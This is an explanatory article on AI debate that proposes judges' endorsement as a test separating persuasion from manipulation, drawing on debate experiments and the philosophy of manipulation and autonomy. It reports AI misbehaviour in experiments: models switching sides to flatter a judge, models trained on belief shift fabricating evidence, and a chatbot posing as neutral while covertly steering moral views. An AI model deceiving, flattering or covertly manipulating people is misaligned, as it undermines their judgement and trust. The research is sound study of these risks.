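# Judges' endorsement of how their minds were changed as a test separating persuasion from manipulation in AI debate

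## AI debate and the problem of rewarding a changed mind

AI debate is a method for training or checking artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two systems, called debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and the one that the judge, usually a person, finds more convincing earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

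Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with independently known correct answers, so that they can count how often the judge ends up right. They can't do this for ethical questions. A judge who changes their mind during a debate on the treatment of animals may have heard a good argument or been tricked, and the verdict looks the same either way. The endorsement test is a proposal for distinguishing these cases by counting a change of belief as persuasion only if the judge endorses it once they understand how it came about.

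### How a debate runs

Debate is meant to help when ordinary human feedback fails because an answer's flaws are too subtle for the judge to find. People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced. For example, someone who cannot do a backflip can still tell whether a robot has done one. When the judge cannot find the flaws in an answer, a second system rewarded for finding them can point them out, and the first can then point out flaws in the criticism.

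In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses. The reward can be partial. In an example from *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a judge who is 75% confident in answer A gives the debater defending A a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one. A language model can also be the judge, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where a model's verdict on a debated mathematics solution serves directly as the reward. Training then adjusts the debaters to make more of the moves that win.

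Whether those moves are honest depends on a claim central to Irving and colleagues' method, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." One of their examples shows why this might hold. Suppose the debaters are asked how many primes lie below some enormous number, and the first debater splits a false total into counts for each half of the range. At least one of those counts must also be false, and the second debater points it out. The first debater then has to split that half, the second picks again, and the dispute soon shrinks to whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

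Debates in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. In one example, two debaters are asked where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them makes a statement the judge can assess.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits, with a weak image classifier as the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance.

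### Where the judge has nothing to check

Parts of a debate about whether eating farmed fish is wrong could end as the prime-number debate does, since a judge can look up how fish farms kill fish or what experiments on pain in fish have found. But if one debater says that the suffering of a fish outweighs the pleasure of a meal and the other denies it, splitting the disagreement further may never yield a fact to look up. The debate then ends with whatever the judge finds compelling, and a debater earns its reward for producing that reaction by any means. It can do so without lying, by selecting true details for their emotional effect, which leaves the opponent no falsehood to refute.

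Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this. They remark that it is easy to doubt debate on complex moral questions while trusting it to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and they ask whether arguments would move people away from mistaken initial moral sentiments. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. They concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive.

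The main safeguard in AI debate is the opposing debater, who can win by pointing out attempts to mislead the judge. This works well when the judge can verify the accusation. On an ethical question, though, the accusation "my opponent is playing on your feelings" is itself another attempt to persuade the judge, made by a debater that benefits if the judge accepts it.

The lack of a ground truth also makes it hard to tell whether debate is working. The formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines a debate's error as the distance between its outcome and the true answer, which researchers cannot compute without knowing that answer. In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving accepted that tests on normative questions need "a source of truth" and suggested two substitutes. Researchers could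 use a question where they are sure of one aspect of the answer. For example, if two résumés are identical except that one has a white-sounding name and the other a black-sounding name, a debater should not be able to win by exploiting the name. Or researchers could find two experts who agree and flip a coin to decide which of them must argue for the opposite view. Both ideas help test a debate format on selected questions, but they don't supply a reward for questions on which informed people remain divided.

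The text of an argument does not always show what kind of influence it exerts. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers had a chatbot discuss an immoral act with people who had rated the act from 1 to 9. They instructed the chatbot to present itself as neutral while secretly pushing the rating in a particular direction. It asked polite questions about neglected alternatives and foreseeable harm to push one way, and about situational pressure and the chance of repairing the damage to push the other. An ethics teacher might raise any of these considerations, so a participant who objected would presumably object to the chatbot secretly selecting among them, which the conversation does not reveal.

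### Two experiments, one with an answer key

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already held strong opinions. Half of its 68 judges, recruited from 650 candidates, held mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half held sceptical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. In each of 448 debate sessions, one copy of the language model GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another that it was false. The debate ran for three rounds, and the judge could question either copy. In another 448 sessions, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one randomly chosen side. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session.

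Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single consultant fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, though the smaller figure could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

For ethical questions, individual changes of mind matter more than the averages. Mainstream judges switched their answer in 24.1% of debate sessions, and in 8.6% of sessions they switched from right to wrong. More than a third of their switches were thus for the worse, compared with about 60% after sessions with a consultant. A reward for switching the judge's answer would still have rewarded good and bad switches alike, and Rahman and colleagues could tell them apart only by using the fact-checkers' labels.

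A newer set of experiments also depended on the researchers knowing the right answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 human judges assess claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser did not improve it. Results were mixed when language models were the judges.

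Much the same team had earlier tried debate on questions with no agreed correct answer. For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who badly needs to pass. They put each question to four language models several times and in different wordings, and counted a stance that a model kept throughout as its prior belief. The debates used the 145 questions on which each of the four models kept its stance.

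Before arguing, a model chose which side to defend. The researchers told it about a judge whose character clashed with its prior belief. For example, they told a model that had put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and inclined to vigilante justice. The models frequently abandoned their own stance for the one the judge seemed likely to hold. They abandoned it far less often when the instructions described no judge. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, actually decided the debates and was told to be objective, so this result concerns the choice of side and does not show that the flattery worked.

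Three further findings bear on what a reward for winning would buy.

- Models won more often when they argued for their own prior belief.
- When a different model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments without knowing where they came from, it tended to rate those that went against the arguing model's belief as clearer and more relevant.
- In debates where one side spoke second in each round, and could answer what the other had just said, the second speaker had a significant advantage in almost every pairing.

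Carro and colleagues take the first finding as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It seems at least as likely that the debaters shared the judge model's leanings, so that a model arguing for its own belief was usually defending an answer the judge already favored. When both sides wrote their statements at the same time, the judge's verdicts on a given question agreed 84.5% of the time, whichever models were debating, which suggests that the judge had leanings of its own.

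Carro and colleagues say they cannot compute the judge's accuracy because there are no labels for the correct answers, though they can report who won. In their experiment, scores for argument quality favoured the arguments that did worse in debate, which makes those scores a doubtful substitute for labels. The second speaker's advantage is another problem. Few people would want to hold a moral view because its defender spoke last, and a judge who learned that speaking order had changed their mind might well change it back. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that studies of debate on ambiguous moral questions have examined debaters' positions, prior beliefs and ways of interacting, but not whether the verdicts were justifiable.

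### The endorsement test

The endorsement test uses the judge's own standards instead of the answer key. This resembles the aim of debate as Irving described it to the Future of Life Institute, which is to approximate what a person would conclude after thinking carefully about a question for a very long time. The test is much less demanding, since the judge only reconsiders one change of belief, with information about what caused it. The test has six steps.

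1. Researchers define their terms. They settle what will count as manipulation, roughly influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and what will count as endorsement.
2. They record the change. The judge states a credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that they give to the claim, before the debate (b0) and after it (b1).
3. They find out what in the debate moved the judge and explain it in an account of influence. After reading the account, the judge states a third credence (b2).
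4. They ask for endorsement. The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 (e) for how far they approve of having been moved in the way the account describes.
5. They test the answers, for instance by planting manipulation in some debates on purpose and seeing whether endorsement falls.
6. They turn the answers into a reward, which depends on e and on the retained change, b2 minus b0.

Suppose a judge hears a debate on whether eating farmed fish is wrong, and their credence that it is wrong rises from 0.40 to 0.75. A debater rewarded only for the shift would get credit for all 0.35 of it. Under the endorsement test, the judge first learns what in the speech moved them. If it was mainly a passage on the evidence that fish feel pain, the judge might stay at 0.75 and approve of the change, so the retained change would be the full 0.35. If it was mainly a story about a single dying fish, which the debater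 added after guessing from the judge's questions that the judge had recently lost a pet, the judge might give a low endorsement score and fall back to 0.45, leaving a retained change of 0.05.

The two measures can also disagree. A judge may resent the story and still stay at 0.75, because it drew their attention to something they now think important. This is the reason for recording both e and b2. A harder problem is that the account of influence can itself be persuasive. A judge could abandon a good change of mind because the account made a fair argument sound like a trick, or approve a bad one because the account was flattering.

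The test remains a proposal, and as of December 2026 no published training run appears to have rewarded debaters for changes of belief that judges endorse. The closest runs train a single speaker and base its reward on the beliefs of a listener, which is also a language model. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, read those beliefs at each turn from the listener model's internal state. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had models play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials and rewarded them almost entirely for the shift in the listener's stated belief, the equivalent of b1 minus b0. When the listener was hard to convince, the models went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six.

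## Deciding what counts as manipulation

Inventing evidence, as the prosecutor models did when their listener was hard to convince, is plain deception, but most of the ways a debater can move a judge are harder to classify. Researchers need a definition of manipulation to decide what to plant as manipulation when they check the endorsement test, and to tell whether a low endorsement score reflects manipulation or something else the judge disliked. The judges don't need a definition, since they only say whether they approve of how the debate moved them.

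Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey revised in 2026, considers whether every influence between coercion and rational persuasion counts. Its examples include guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, exaggeration and making someone doubt their own judgement. These have little obvious in common, and each of the main definitions fits some much better than others.

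### Bypassing reason

One natural idea is that manipulation changes people's minds without engaging their ability to weigh reasons. The clearest case is subliminal advertising as people commonly, and probably wrongly, imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes the viewer want a drink. Hypnosis and conditioning are similar.

Taken literally, this definition leaves out nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation. The target of a guilt trip, or of a nagging child, still deliberates about what to do. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes a candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win over religious voters. This works only because the voters infer from the way he talks that he is probably like them, which gives them a reason to vote for him. A judge also reads and thinks about a debater's arguments, so researchers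 who used the literal definition would find almost no manipulation in debates.

Under a looser definition, manipulation is any non-rational influence on deliberation. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This definition includes guilt trips, but also much that seems innocent. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, yet the pictures aren't obviously manipulative. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks others to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions, and often relies more on feelings than on facts. Even dressing up for a job interview is an attempt at non-rational influence, because one smart outfit is poor evidence of what a person is usually like.

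Even if we count feeling and imagination as part of reasoning, we still have to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and that is more or less the original question.

This difficulty matters a great deal for debates on ethical questions, where feeling and imagination often legitimately inform people's judgments. A judge may know how a fish farm kills its fish but never have considered what that is like for the fish. A vivid description can correct this without adding any facts. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, draws on the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions direct attention, as when fear makes someone notice an approaching tornado. Emotions work properly when they direct attention to the important facts. If researchers treated every emotional appeal as manipulation, debaters would learn to avoid such appeals,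 and a side whose case depends on imagining another creature's experience would lose a legitimate way to argue it.

### Hidden influence

Perhaps manipulation is influence that its target doesn't notice. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, writing about online manipulation in 2019, defined it as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. One of Gorin's cases fits this definition well. A ninety-year-old patient insists on a scarce treatment that her doctor thinks would be futile. The doctor tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do. Both statements are true, and she turns the treatment down without realising that the wording changed her mind.

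Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the definition of manipulation as hidden influence but explains its theoretical appeal. If influence is open and the target goes along willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it, and if the target goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring manipulation to be hidden distinguishes it from both.

But people often manipulate each other openly. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* describes Janice, who has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, but he spends the weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels guilty and cancels, though she may see exactly what he is doing. Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024) notes that Susser and colleagues would class such open influence as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons,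 or coercion. Neither label seems right, since the father isn't giving his real objection and Janice remains free to go.

When manipulation is hidden, an accurate account of the influence removes what made it manipulative, and the judge's third credence, b2, shows what is left. But a guilt trip can work in plain sight, so telling Janice what her father did gives her no new information. If a debater has shamed a judge into agreement, only a low endorsement score may reveal the problem.

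### Trickery and misplaced feeling

On another family of accounts, manipulators trick people into a faulty state of mind. The philosopher Claudia Mills described manipulators as passing off bad reasons as good ones while knowing that they are bad. Noggle's version is broader. It treats manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to the situation.
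- Desires should match what the person believes they have most reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to facts in proportion to their relevance.

The model case is Shakespeare's Iago, who persuades Othello that Desdemona has been unfaithful, largely through insinuation and red herrings such as a misplaced handkerchief, and then exploits his jealousy. The account also counts deliberate omission as manipulation, as when a charity's fundraisers don't mention that most donations go on overheads, including large salaries.

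This account is useful for moral argument because it allows the same kind of appeal to be manipulative in one case and innocent in another. Suppose someone describes starving children so vividly that the listener becomes sad enough to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Noggle does not count this as manipulation, even though it works through feeling. Barnhill gives similar examples. Janice's father manipulates her when he makes her feel guilty about a harmless holiday, but not when he makes her feel guilty about embezzling from her employer. Baking cookies before showing a house to buyers is manipulative because a pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house, but a bakery that wafts the same smell out of its window is not manipulating anyone, since the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie.

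Barnhill also narrows the account by treating lying and intimidation as separate wrongs and by requiring that manipulation make people fall short in ways that go against their self-interest, either typically or in the circumstances. This requirement excludes cases like an adviser truthfully telling a president that a war would help his re-election. The adviser makes the president too self-interested, but seems to be informing and advising him rather than manipulating him.

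Noggle considers whether the ideals that count should be objective, the listener's or the influencer's. Objective standards for how angry or ashamed someone should be may not exist. Applying objective standards to an ethical question, such as how much weight a fish's suffering deserves, would also assume an answer to what the debaters are arguing about. Noggle chooses the influencer's ideals, partly to keep a parallel with lying (a liar asserts what the liar believes to be false) and partly so that people can tell when they are manipulating someone.

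Judging influence by the influencer's own standards has awkward results. Noggle accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, though the behaviour may be wrong in other ways. Werner adds the case of a racist school principal who talks down to a student to instil the fear he sincerely considers proper for her. Egon is a more extreme case. He believes that other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. By his own standards he never leads anyone astray, so he could lie to people, flatter them and frighten them without counting as a manipulator. A debater trained only to win is similar. It may have no view about how the judge ought to feel about fish, and if it has one, researchers would have to find out what it is before they could apply the standard.

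The endorsement test in effect uses the listener's ideals as the standard, an option Noggle rejected because influencers often don't know those ideals and so could manipulate people unknowingly. That is a serious problem for a rule meant to guide someone's conscience. It is less serious in training, where researchers can ask the judge and use the answer to set the debater's reward. But the test also relies on the judge's standards, even when they are bad. A judge who thinks racial fear is appropriate may well endorse a speech that inflames it.

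### Pressure

Trickery accounts don't easily cover tactics that work by making refusal unpleasant. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of a terrible cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. His threat seems manipulative, but he needn't be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

Some philosophers place manipulation on a scale of pressure between rational persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion. In an early example from medical ethics by Faden, Beauchamp and King, a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. This account covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, but it leaves out Iago, who misleads Othello without pressuring him to do anything. Most of its defenders accept this and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

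Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases than either account alone, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle has more recently proposed that both induce mistakes, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. On this view, trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. Whether pressure always works this way is disputed.

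Pressure is a particular problem for measuring persuasion because it can change what people do without changing what they think. Janice can cancel her trip without coming to believe that Brazil is dangerous. Similarly, a judge might report a higher credence after a debate because the debater implied that only a heartless person would disagree. The move from b0 to b1 would then overstate how much the judge's belief changed.

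### Indifference to reasons and interference with them

Klenk argues that manipulators all fail to care whether their methods help the listener see reasons. People who persuade choose a method because it does this, and would choose another if it didn't, while manipulators choose whatever works. This carelessness explains why trickery and pressure both count as manipulation, as do sulking and other tactics that people use without a conscious plan. Emotional appeals can still be persuasion, since a picture or a display of feeling can help someone recognise a reason.

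On this account, a barrister who presents a sound argument purely because it will win the case would be manipulating the jury. Similarly, an AI debater rewarded only for winning has learned to pick whatever wins, so all its speeches would count as manipulative, including the fair ones. That is a reasonable criticism of the reward, but it doesn't help researchers distinguish fair speeches from manipulative ones.

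Another approach defines manipulation by the damage it does to the target's reasoning. Massimo Renzo (2025), as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason. On this view the manipulator uses the target's reasoning instead of bypassing it, which fits the candidate who quotes Scripture and the father who exaggerates his fears. Gorin (2018) defended a related view, that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

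These accounts depend on which reasons matter, as one of Gorin's earlier cases illustrates. Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God and that a meaningless life is not worth living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them through carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James hasn't interfered with anything if what matters is Jacques's reasons as he sees them, but he has exploited a terrible mistake if what matters is the reasons Jacques really had. In an ethical debate, the debaters will often disagree about which reasons a person really has.

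### Manipulating with true statements and sound arguments

The case of Jacques belongs to a larger group in which nobody says anything false. Gorin argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one example, a man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. He spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments to earn her trust, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If she later finds his diary, she can reasonably conclude that he was manipulating her all along.

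She should stop trusting him, but it is less clear that she should change her mind about anything he told her, since the arguments were sound and the advice was good. In the endorsement test, e might fall while b2 stayed the same. A reward meant to prevent unjustified changes of belief should probably still give some credit for such arguments. But a judge who meets the same debater many times would also need protection against a debater who builds trust through honest debates and then exploits it in a dishonest one.

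Speakers can do more direct damage with true statements when they select them to mislead. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is trying to persuade Bob of her strongly pro-choice position on abortion. She withholds some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as a reason for caution, because she thinks he would be wrong to do so. Everything she tells him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

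Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it. The speaker aims to persuade the listener, believes the conclusion is true and justified, and knows of true information that the listener might treat as important evidence against it. The speaker deliberately withholds this information for fear that it would mislead the listener, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect this. Emphasising one's best arguments doesn't count, nor does leaving things out because time is short.

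Unlike Noggle's account, this one covers speakers who sincerely regard the missing evidence as misleading. Breakey objects that rational manipulation fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work if the listener understands and consents to it. The endorsement test is similar, but it applies after the belief has changed. Breakey also observes that beliefs formed this way are vulnerable if the suppressed evidence turns up later. Revealing the omission to Bob would probably require telling him the missing facts, so researchers would need to separate his reaction to those facts from his reaction to Anna's silence.

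The requirement about expectations matters a great deal for AI debate. Breakey exempts openly adversarial settings, since people who listen to a salesman or a lawyer know they are hearing one side. A judge in a debate knows this too, and the opposing debater can supply what the first leaves out. One-sidedness is therefore much less objectionable in a debate than in a chatbot that presents itself as neutral while steering people's moral ratings. But both debaters may leave out the same evidence, perhaps because it would help neither of them. And people used to chatbots as helpful assistants may not expect a debater to hold things back, even after reading the rules. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is still possible when expectations are this unclear.

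### Definitions written for AI systems

Most of these accounts refer to the manipulator's intent, which makes them awkward to apply to a language model. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four parts: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, how covert the influence is, and whether it causes harm.

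They keep intent but define it by how the system behaves, without claiming that it has a mind. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One could look for evidence of this by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. The models in Carro and colleagues' experiment adapted in a similar way, switching sides to suit the judge in their instructions.

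Other researchers leave intent out of their definitions. Carroll and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues define manipulation by language agents by whether it benefits the system and how it affects people, for example by bypassing their deliberation or putting them in a faulty state of mind. Kenton and colleagues concede that this may wrongly include a harmless story that plays on the emotions, which is the same problem that loose bypassing accounts have. Carroll and colleagues worry instead that a system trying out random behaviour in training might do something covert and harmful once, by accident, and it seems odd to call that manipulation.

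Of the four parts, covertness is the most useful for distinguishing one speech from another. Intent matters less when giving rewards, because if a misleading passage wins, training will make such passages more common even if the debater produced the first one by accident. The incentive to influence the judge is present in every speech, and researchers can't decide which changes of moral belief are harmful without already knowing the right answers.

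Carroll and colleagues come very close to the endorsement test by connecting covertness to consent. They argue that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded. For systems that recommend content, they also suggest asking users afterward whether they approve of a change. Their claim that influence is coercion when people are aware of it but don't assent to it is less convincing. Janice knows what her father is doing and needn't approve of it, yet he hasn't coerced her. A low endorsement score after a full explanation can therefore still indicate manipulation.

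### Five moves in a debate

Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen both argue that no set of conditions is necessary and sufficient for manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill's later work includes a practical alternative, which is to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. This suits the endorsement test well, because an account of influence given to the judge can include the fact that a debater left out a study and avoid the word "manipulation", which would suggest how the judge ought to react.

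To compare the accounts, suppose a debater argues that eating farmed fish is wrong and makes one of five moves. It could leave out a sound study that the judge would have wanted to see. It could tell the judge that people as thoughtful as the judge usually come to agree. It could tell a true and vivid story about the death of one fish. It could cite a nonexistent biologist as a leading expert. Or it could give a valid argument from true premises. In each case, the debater makes the move only because it expects the move to win the debate.

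The table applies each account to these moves. Its last row gives plausible guesses about how the judge would respond to learning of each move, and experiments would have to check them. The guesses match none of the accounts exactly. The guess about flattery is particularly doubtful, since judges may not believe that it worked on them. The guess about the victim's story is doubtful too, since the judge may stand by what the story showed them.

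| Is it manipulation? | Selective evidence | Flattery | A victim's story | False authority | A valid argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (literal) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bypassing reason (any non-rational influence) | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless the judge expects it | Yes, if the judge doesn't notice | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery, by the debater's own ideals | Yes, if the debater considers the study relevant | Yes, if the debater considers the praise irrelevant | Only if the debater considers the feeling excessive | Yes | No |
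| Pressure | No | Only if it makes disagreeing awkward | Only if it shames the judge into agreeing | No | No |
| Careless influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interference with responding to reasons | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, if deliberate | Only if the debater means to distort the judge's weighing | Yes | No |
| **Would knowing change the judge's mind?** | Often, if the study matters to them | Perhaps, if they accept that it worked | Sometimes | Usually, if they relied on the expert | Rarely |

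## Deciding what endorsement means

Suppose the judge in the farmed-fish debate learns that flattery helped change their mind, and a researcher asks whether they endorse the change. The judge might think the question is about their new opinion, about the way the debater won them over, or about what they would have done if they had noticed the flattery at the time. The answers can differ, so researchers have to decide which one the endorsement score, e, should record.

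### Three things a judge might endorse

A judge can endorse the new belief. For example, suppose their credence that eating farmed fish is wrong has risen from 0.40 to 0.75, and after reading the account of influence they still think 0.75 is about right. They can also endorse the process, approving in hindsight of how the debater moved them. Or they can think that during the debate, when they still had their old opinion, they would not have resisted the process if they had seen it at work.

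The judge who resents the story of the dying fish and still keeps a credence of 0.75 endorses the belief but not the process. Another judge may be glad that evidence about pain changed their mind, but notice on rereading the passage that the experiments used only trout. This judge endorses the process but lowers their credence.

Approving of a process in hindsight also differs from being willing to let it happen. Someone who loves eating fish might be glad they read a description of slaughter, even though they might have stopped reading if they had noticed it changing their opinion. Someone else might notice and enjoy flattery, let it pass because they think it isn't affecting their opinion, and object only when they learn that it did.

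In the endorsement test, b2 shows whether the judge keeps the belief, and e shows whether they approve of the process. Neither score measures whether they would have resisted the process, although one of the main philosophical accounts of what makes a state of mind a person's own depends on that.

### Autonomy and the history of a desire

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, asks when people's preferences are their own, given that nobody forms their values out of nothing. Earlier accounts by Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt looked at the person's present attitude, so that a desire counts as someone's own if they identify with it. Others looked at whether all of a person's desires fit together. Christman points out that brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, and even a coherent life plan. His own account therefore looks at how a desire developed.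 Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. The lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and would not have done so in the hypothetical case.
3. The self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

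The hypothetical half of the first condition matters most, because people often fail to notice what is influencing them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from a biased AI system. Their own opinions moved 13 percentage points towards the ones it suggested, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. The rest didn't resist, but that is little evidence of whether they would have minded the influence had they known about it.

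Christman sets a low standard of rationality, which mainly requires that the person's beliefs contain no obvious contradictions. He argues that if autonomy required objectively good reasons, it would no longer depend on the decisions and judgments of actual people.

Mele objects that the third condition covers only the person's reflection on how the desire developed, and doesn't require them to be rational now. For example, someone might have taken up gambling while thinking clearly, but since lost the ability to think rationally about it. Christman conceded in a letter to Mele that he wanted the condition to cover the present too. A judge likewise has to be thinking clearly both during the debate and when they give their endorsement score.

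Christman (1993) mentions two further problems in his published reply, *Defending Historical Autonomy*. First, many accidents could affect what a person would have done in a hypothetical situation. A judge might have objected to the flattery if they had noticed it on a bad day and laughed at it on a good one. Second, people's attitude to a trait may differ from their attitude to its history. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. The judge who resents the story of the fish but keeps the belief likewise views the result differently from the process.

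Christman later weakened the requirement. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the 2009 version, under which a person is autonomous if they would not feel alienated from a trait when reflecting on it in light of its history. Alienation here means feeling constrained by the trait and definitely wanting to repudiate it. Christman made the change because people have mixed feelings about much of themselves, so wholehearted endorsement is too much to ask.

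Quante replies that the new condition is ambiguous. It is too weak if it rules out only deep alienation, but as strict as requiring wholehearted endorsement if it rules out every kind. He prefers to presume that people are autonomous until something challenges this.

Researchers face the same choice when they decide what a middling endorsement score means, since many judges will have no strong feelings about how a debater changed their mind. If the score measures enthusiasm, a dull but fair argument will score badly. If it measures only the absence of outrage, debaters won't be penalized for tactics the judge finds mildly distasteful. Quante's presumption suggests a compromise in which a judge who has read the account and has no objection gives a fairly high score, and a low score indicates a definite complaint.

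The presumption is reasonable only if the judge has understood the account. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about autonomy in general. They describe authentic values as a person's own and not the result of manipulation or deception, and add that people need competence, including understanding and self-regulation, to give informed endorsement to their reasons. They also distinguish what people want in the moment from what they say they want after more time to reflect. A judge who clicks "approve" to finish the session has not given the kind of endorsement any of these writers mean.

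### From desires to beliefs

Christman wrote mainly about desires, and in 1991 he left open whether his model applied to beliefs. In his reply to Mele, he extended it to values, character traits and many other psychological states. Applying the model to a change of credence alters it in at least two ways.

Christman's account puts no limits on which processes a person may accept. He argues that for any process said to destroy autonomy, we can imagine a person who autonomously wants to make her choices that way, and those choices would still be her own. This is plausible for desires and decisions. A traveller who lets a coin choose between Alaska and Bali is still making her own choice. But agreeing to let a coin settle whether fish feel pain does not make it reasonable to believe the result. So when the new attitude is a belief, the judge has to approve of the process as a way of working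 out what to think, and not merely as an acceptable way to be treated. A judge who says "I don't mind, it was a lovely story" has only accepted how she was treated.

Resistance also means something different for beliefs than for desires. It often makes sense to resist a desire because of where it leads, as when a former smoker leaves a room full of cigarettes, but resisting a belief for that reason is usually a fault. The judge who loves eating fish might have stopped reading a sound argument because they disliked its conclusion. Taken literally, Christman's first condition would count that resistance against the argument, although his ban on self-deception might exclude some such cases. It is safer to count only resistance to the method. One check is whether the judge would object to the same move if the opposing debater had made it.

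Moral beliefs fall somewhere between ordinary factual beliefs and desires. A judge who comes to think that eating farmed fish is wrong may have learned something about fish, started to care more about them, or both. Evidence bears on what the judge learned as it does on any factual belief. The judge's own considered attitude has more authority on how much they now care, and Christman's account applies more directly there.

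### Beliefs that depend on someone's power

Political philosophers developed a related test, designed for beliefs, to criticise ideology. Aytac (2022) describes two versions in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*. Raymond Geuss, writing about the social theorists of the Frankfurt School, asked whether a belief is "reflectively unacceptable", meaning that its holders would find after proper reflection that they had no genuine reason to hold it. Bernard Williams proposed a narrower critical theory principle, which disregards people's acceptance of a justification for power if the same power produced that acceptance. Under this principle, a state can't show that its rule is legitimate by citing the agreement of citizens it has indoctrinated.

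Williams also framed the principle as a test that people could apply to themselves. If someone learns that the "sole reason" they accept a moral claim is that somebody's power made them accept it, they no longer have any reason to accept it. Aytac explains this as a problem of circular reasoning. Suppose people believe that their society is just, and believe it because their instructors told them so. If they then ask why they should trust the instructors, their only grounds are what the instructors taught them about who deserves trust, which they cannot check independently.

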